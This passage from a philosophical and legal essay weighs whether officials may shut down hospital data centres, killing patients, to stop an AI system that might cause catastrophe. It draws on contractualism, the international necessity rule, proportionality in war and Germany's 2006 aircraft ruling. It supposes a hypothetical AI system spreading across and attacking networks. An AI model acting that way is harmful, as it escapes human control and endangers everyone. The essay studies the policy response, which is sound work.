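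Lazar rejects the long-run argument for expected value because deontologists don't think good long-run results justify violating people's rights. But if the reason not to kill has only finite weight, a large enough V can still outweigh it.

Deontologists could prevent this with a form of bounded value that limits only the benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An act that is certain to kill someone is then always wrong, but one with up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so can be acceptable if the benefit is large enough.

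As with other forms of bounded value, saving many people makes saving one more count for less. In Barrington's example, Gary runs a charity and will save 5 million people today by getting to work. He can drive an ordinary car, or spend an extra dollar to drive one that removes enough carbon from the air to save one more life. If all those rescues together can't be worth more than five times as much as the first, saving the last life adds almost no value, and Gary should keep the dollar.

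### Each person's risk and the people who die

Some deontologists are contractualists, who think an act is wrong if it violates rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Ex ante contractualists assess each person's objections by their prospects beforehand, while ex post contractualists assess them by what actually happens to that person.

Most of us accept a tiny risk of being run over in return for the convenience of cars, so a rule that permits driving seems good for everyone beforehand. But if everyone follows it, some people will certainly die, and it is hard to justify their deaths by pointing to the time that many other people saved.

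If we judge by people's prospects beforehand, the shutdown has one advantage over the surgeon's plan because it also protects the patients from the AI system. Suppose the shutdown raises each inpatient's risk of death by 1 in 100. It still improves that patient's chance of survival if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100, which in the running example means p is above 10 per cent. This holds whether the patient has one year left to live or forty, because they would lose the same amount of time whether the shutdown or the catastrophe killed them. If p is below 10 per cent, officials are making the patients worse off for the benefit of others.

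Officials could instead consider people's prospects before anyone knows who will be in hospital. Kowalczyk's reasoning then gives the usual break-even p of 1 in 1.6 million, but only if everyone on Earth is equally likely to be a patient at the hospitals that lose their computers. If all 500 victims come from a country of 60 million, the average resident has a 1 in 120,000 chance of being one of them. The shutdown improves that resident's prospects only if p is above 1 in 12,000.

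Residents might reasonably accept a lower threshold if other countries agreed to take similar risks for them. Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Someone who spends a week of every month in hospital would bear much more of the risk than the average resident, and could fairly ask for something in return, such as guaranteed backup equipment.

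Like Kowalczyk's argument, this approach leaves out future people who would never exist if the catastrophe happened, so officials can limit their count to people alive today without choosing a probability floor.

The shutdown is much harder to defend if contractualists judge it by who actually dies. When p is one in a million, 500 people will die and almost certainly nobody will benefit. Supporters can reply that if officials leave the system running and it kills everyone, each of 8 billion people will have an equally strong objection. But that outcome is very unlikely, and if contractualists discount those objections by their probability, they are judging by prior risk again. If they don't discount them, a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe would count as much as a certain one.

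### Three legal tests

Lawyers have developed three tests for some similar choices. None includes a minimum probability of disaster, but all make it hard to justify the deaths of innocent people by appealing to a remote danger.

| Test | When it applies | Danger or benefit required | Limit on harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity (Article 25) | A state breaks an international obligation | A grave and imminent peril that the state cannot avert in any other way | No serious harm to an essential interest of the other states concerned or the international community |
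| Proportionality in war | An attack in an armed conflict | A "concrete and direct" military advantage | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive in comparison |
| The 2006 German ruling | A German law that lets the state shoot down aircraft | A present danger to human lives | No deliberate killing of innocent people on board |

### Necessity

Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out when a state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation. It could apply if a government closed a data centre that it had agreed by treaty to keep open for hospitals in a neighbouring country. It doesn't cover what a government may do to patients in its own country.

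The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which the judges applied an earlier draft of the rule. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and hydroelectric plants on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared damage to the environment, including Budapest's drinking water, and it pleaded necessity before the court.

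The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument. It accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment but found that scientific uncertainty alone could not establish a peril, writing that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice". It added that imminence requires far more than possibility, although a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

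Hungary could also have dealt with the dangers by adding gravel to the river to replace what the water carried away, and by treating the water before people drank it. These measures would have cost more, but the judges did not consider that an excuse.

A government that pleaded necessity because of a one in a million chance of catastrophe would presumably lose too. But it is unclear how much higher the probability would have to be. Some uncertainty about the future doesn't rule out the plea if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Logs showing that an AI system was spreading and attacking other networks might be enough, even if nobody could be sure how the attack would end.

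The government would still have to show that it could not have stopped the system in a less harmful way. It could also lose the plea if it had contributed substantially to the emergency, for example by developing the AI system. Necessity would excuse the shutdown only while it lasted, after which the government would have to reconnect its neighbour's hospitals. The International Court of Justice explained that a treaty survives a state of necessity, and that the duty to comply with it returns as soon as the necessity ends.

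Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* disaster was much easier to defend than Hungary's decision. In 1967, the tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill oil. Britain tried several remedies and then bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, but no other country protested. When Britain bombed the ship, oil was already in the sea, so anyone could see the danger.

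### Proportionality in war

The law of armed conflict applies to attacks, such as an air strike or perhaps a destructive cyberattack on an enemy's data centre. It wouldn't normally apply if a government closed a data centre on its own territory in peacetime. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians, and also attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

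The proportionality rule is closer to the expected-value rule than the necessity test is, because commanders compare the harm and the advantage they expect without having to be certain of either. But the advantage must be "concrete and direct", which lawyers generally read as excluding advantages that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the distant future. On that reading, a commander could not justify destroying a hospital's computers by citing the expected value of a one in a trillion chance of saving all future generations.

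The advantage must also be military. Stopping an AI system that an enemy was using to direct missiles would qualify, but stopping a system that nobody controlled from causing human extinction might not. The protocol gives no formula for "excessive", so two honest commanders could disagree about whether 500 deaths were too many.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Two years later, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the law void.

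The judges held that the law violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity because it treated them as objects "killed as a means to save others". They held this even though, strictly speaking, the air force doesn't need the passengers to die, just as officials don't need the patients to die. A German government therefore couldn't rely on calling such deaths a side effect.

The court also rejected several arguments that supporters of a data-centre shutdown might use. One was that the passengers would soon have died anyway. The judges answered that a life has the same protection however short it will be, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. Another was that people who board a plane accept that the state might shoot it down, which the judges called an "entirely preposterous fiction". The same objection applies to a shutdown that would kill hospital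 patients, who haven't agreed to die in an AI emergency.

Associations of pilots and cabin crew had warned that the minister would have to rely on vague and rapidly changing information. The judges agreed that the facts would often be uncertain, but held that parliament could not authorise officials to kill the passengers even if the officials knew that shooting down the plane would save more people than it killed.

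The judges saw no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, who could save themselves by giving up the attack. (The law was void even for these cases because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.) An AI system on a server is more like an unmanned aircraft than one carrying passengers, and the patients are more like people on the ground whom the wreckage might hit.

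The state also has to protect people on the ground, and the judgment draws on advice from the hearing that the air force should not shoot if falling debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area. By analogy, a shutdown that will almost certainly kill hundreds of patients looks unacceptable, but one with a small chance of killing a patient might be allowed. Such a rule limits the probability of killing someone, whereas a probability floor applies to the danger that officials are trying to prevent.

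The ruling's implications for extinction are less clear. Some lawyers had argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if that is the only way to save the community from an attack aimed at destroying it. The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the aviation law dealt with smaller attacks. A German government facing a likely AI catastrophe could try to argue that it does, but would have to explain why a duty to resist attacks on society also covers an AI system that nobody is directing.

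### Waiting for proof

Critics of these demanding standards say that by the time anyone can prove a catastrophe is coming, it may be too late to prevent it. Environmental lawyers have long made this argument. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Bostrom makes a stronger version of the argument about existential risks. He argues that societies usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, which is impossible if the first error causes human extinction.

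A deontological threshold can have this effect even if officials respond sensibly to evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of being genuine, and a genuine one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction. Acting immediately would save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is much more than the 500 people it would kill, but far less than the 500,000 required by a theory that counts a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. So officials wait an hour and confirm that the alarm is genuine.

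If the shutdown still removed a tenth of the risk, it would now save 800,000 lives in expectation, and officials could go ahead. But suppose the AI system has used the hour to spread, and a shutdown would now remove only a twentieth of the risk. It would then save 400,000 lives in expectation, which is still too few to permit it. Officials would remain barred from acting even though they now have the evidence, and they would have missed the time when they could have done the most good.

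This is a good argument for acting before there is proof, but waiting is sometimes right even under the expected-value rule. If the hour's delay reduced the shutdown's effect by only a hundredth, officials should wait, because 99 times out of 100 they would find that the alarm was false and they had no reason to kill anyone.

Precaution is easier to defend when people stand to lose only money or time. In 1893, Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas before the season began, because it feared that hunters would wipe out the seals. If that fear was exaggerated, some hunters lost a season's income, whereas shutting down an AI system by mistake would kill 500 patients. Precautions can also cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Lazar notes that many of Australia's fiercest bushfires began as controlled burns that firefighters had lit to reduce the danger of fire.

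The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are unlikely to kill anyone, such as isolating part of a network or moving fragile patients to a hospital with its own computers. When a hijacker circled over Frankfurt in 2003, for example, the police evacuated the city centre while a helicopter and two fighter jets watched the plane. After about half an hour, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest.
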